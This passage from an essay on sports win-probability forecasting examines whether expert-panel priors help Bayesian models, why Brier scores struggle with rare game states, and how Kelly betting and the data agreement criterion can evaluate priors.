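Both Bayesian models clearly beat the random forest, but this doesn't show that the panel helped. The Bayesian models also use different inputs (the expected score and the expected number of possessions left) and pool neighbouring states. Maddox and colleagues observe that the random forest's forecasts move too quickly towards 0 or 1 early in a game. Pooling could prevent that even with a flat prior.

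They again tuned the weights on the seasons used for scoring. The best formula was

w = 0.09589 + 0.00018 × seconds played + 0.02523 × lead

With a seven-point lead at half-time, w is 0.60, so an in-game estimate of 75% and a pre-game probability of 60% give a forecast of 69%. The formula works less well at the very end of a game. With a three-point lead and one second left, w is only 0.82, so a team with a pre-game probability of 20% gets a forecast of at most 86%.

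Adding a term for the square of the lead worsened the score to 0.1265. When the test data determine the coefficients, the longer formula should score at least as well as the simpler one, because setting the extra coefficient to zero makes them identical. The computer search probably stopped before it found the best coefficients. The gain from the adjustment is still too large to be an effect of tuning, since a weight that depends only on time scored 0.1272.

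The football and basketball scores can't be compared because even a perfect model has a Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, and that average depends on how one-sided the games are. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect model would score 0.167. *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data* (2023) warns for a similar reason that a low Brier score doesn't guarantee good general performance.

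### The missing comparison

Neither panel study reports results with any prior other than the panel's, so we know how well the whole model did but not how much the panel contributed. Maddox and colleagues could easily test this by rerunning the model on the same games, with the same windows and adjustment, using Beta(1,1) in every cell and then hand-set priors. No later study seems to have done this.

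The college basketball study is the closest substitute, and the choice of prior hardly mattered in it. But its priors carried less weight than most of those fitted to the NBA panel's answers, so the NBA priors could help or harm forecasts more.

An overall Brier score might not show whether the prior helps or hurts, because the cells where the prior matters most are rare. In the college test, the raw-rate model had no estimate for 12,733 of the 26,047,200 game-seconds, or about 0.05%. Maddox and colleagues left these out when they scored that model. If it had forecast 50% for them, its overall score would have been only about 0.0001 worse.

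A single bad cell has even less effect. In February 2018, Drexel trailed Delaware by 34 points in the first half and won 85–83. Some of the states in that game had never occurred before, so the raw win rate for a home team in those states is 100%. If another home team spent five minutes in such states during the test seasons and lost, all 300 forecasts would be as wrong as possible, but together they would add only 0.00001 to the average.

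The obvious solution is to score rare cells separately, but this takes many games. Suppose that one forecast is exactly right and another is off by d. The average gap in their Brier scores is d², and the gap in a single game has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). For the average gap to be twice its standard error, the number of games must be

16p(1 − p)/d²

If the true probability is 90%, detecting an error of five percentage points takes 576 games. Rare states have fewer games than that, so the test has to combine many of them.

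Brill and colleagues found that machine-learning estimates in their simulated football game had much more bias at the beginning, when large leads seldom occur. They suggest instead estimating how the game moves from one state to the next and then simulating the rest of the game, which might reduce the need for a prior. Each play then supplies its own information instead of sharing one final result with the other plays, but the simplified model of the game introduces bias.

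### Scoring by betting

Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, found that averaging the Brier score over a game can be a poor way to choose between models. He simulated games in which two teams play until one has at least 100 points and leads by two. When Team A had a 50% chance of winning each point, he compared the correct model with one that used 53%. The correct model had the better average Brier score in only 49.9% of 10,000 games. The wrong model always overestimates Team A's chance of winning, so it tends to score better when Team A wins, which is half the time.

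Beuoy instead lets the models bet against each other during the game. Each starts with the same amount of money and uses the Kelly criterion, staking the amount that maximizes its expected long-run growth. The odds are set so that the bets balance, and the models bet again whenever their forecasts change. A model's score is the money it has left, which can be read as the probability that the model is the correct one.

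In the example above, the correct model finished with more money in 55.1% of games. When the true chance was 53% and the wrong model assumed 50%, betting picked the correct model in 76.3% of games, while the Brier score picked it in 80.5%. Betting gained the advantage when the money carried over from game to game. After 50 games, it was at least as accurate as the usual scores in 108 of 110 combinations of correct and wrong models.

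Betting was especially good at detecting models whose forecasts moved too much. When the wrong model overreacted to the last ten points, betting identified the correct one in 96.0% of games, while the Brier score did so in 80.2%. Betting could help test a panel's priors, which change abruptly between time ranges. A forecast that drops several percentage points in one second while the score stays the same would lose money to a steadier one. But Beuoy's simulations always include a correct model, and a comparison between a panel's prior and a flat one probably would not.

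### Checking a prior against results

A forecaster can also compare the prior with the data directly. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) uses a measure that Bousquet proposed in 2008. The method updates a low-information benchmark prior with the data to get a reference distribution, then measures how far the expert's prior and the benchmark are from that reference.

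The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a reference density f and another density g is

KL(f, g) = ∫ f(p) · ln(f(p)/g(p)) dp

It is zero when the two are the same and grows as g gives less weight to the values that f favours. The data agreement criterion is the ratio

DAC = KL(reference, expert's prior) / KL(reference, benchmark)

A value above 1 means the expert's prior is further from the data than the benchmark is, which Veen and colleagues call a conflict.

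Four directors at a financial institution predicted the average turnover of its 104 professionals, and their forecasts scored 0.07, 0.56, 1.12 and 2.26, where lower is better. The directors who scored 0.56 and 1.12 gave almost the same central estimate, 2.15 and 2.16 on a rescaled measure, while the data gave 2.29. The director who scored 1.12 was more confident, with a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.09.

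The cutoff of 1 depends on the benchmark. Veen and colleagues used a flat distribution from 0 to 5. A flat distribution from 0 to 50 would have lowered 1.12 to about 0.59, removing the conflict without changing the ranking. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Beta(1,1) is a less arbitrary benchmark for them.

With that benchmark, the table gives the criterion for the panel's Beta(19,7) prior and several invented records.

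| Wins in 20 games | DAC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 |
| 12 | 1.34 |
| 15 | 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.61 |
| 18 | 1.42 |

The prior passes if the team won between 13 and 17 games. Over thousands of games, it passes if the win rate is between about 58% and 88%. Beta(328,2) is much narrower, and fails if trailing teams come back in more than about 2.4% of games.

The criterion doesn't work when there are few games. For the home team 18 points behind, the panel's prior is Beta(6,54), and a single win gives a value of 325. If the team had lost, as the panel expected, the value would still be 77. One game leaves the reference distribution very wide, so any narrow prior is far from it, even a correct one. Box's test, which gave no warning after the single win, is better for cells with so few games.

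A forecaster can also add up the results from many rare cells, counting each game once. Suppose, with invented counts, that the panel's priors predict 16 comebacks in 200 such games and 30 occur. If the priors were right, the total would usually fall between about 8 and 24, so 30 would be strong evidence that the panel was too confident in the leading teams.
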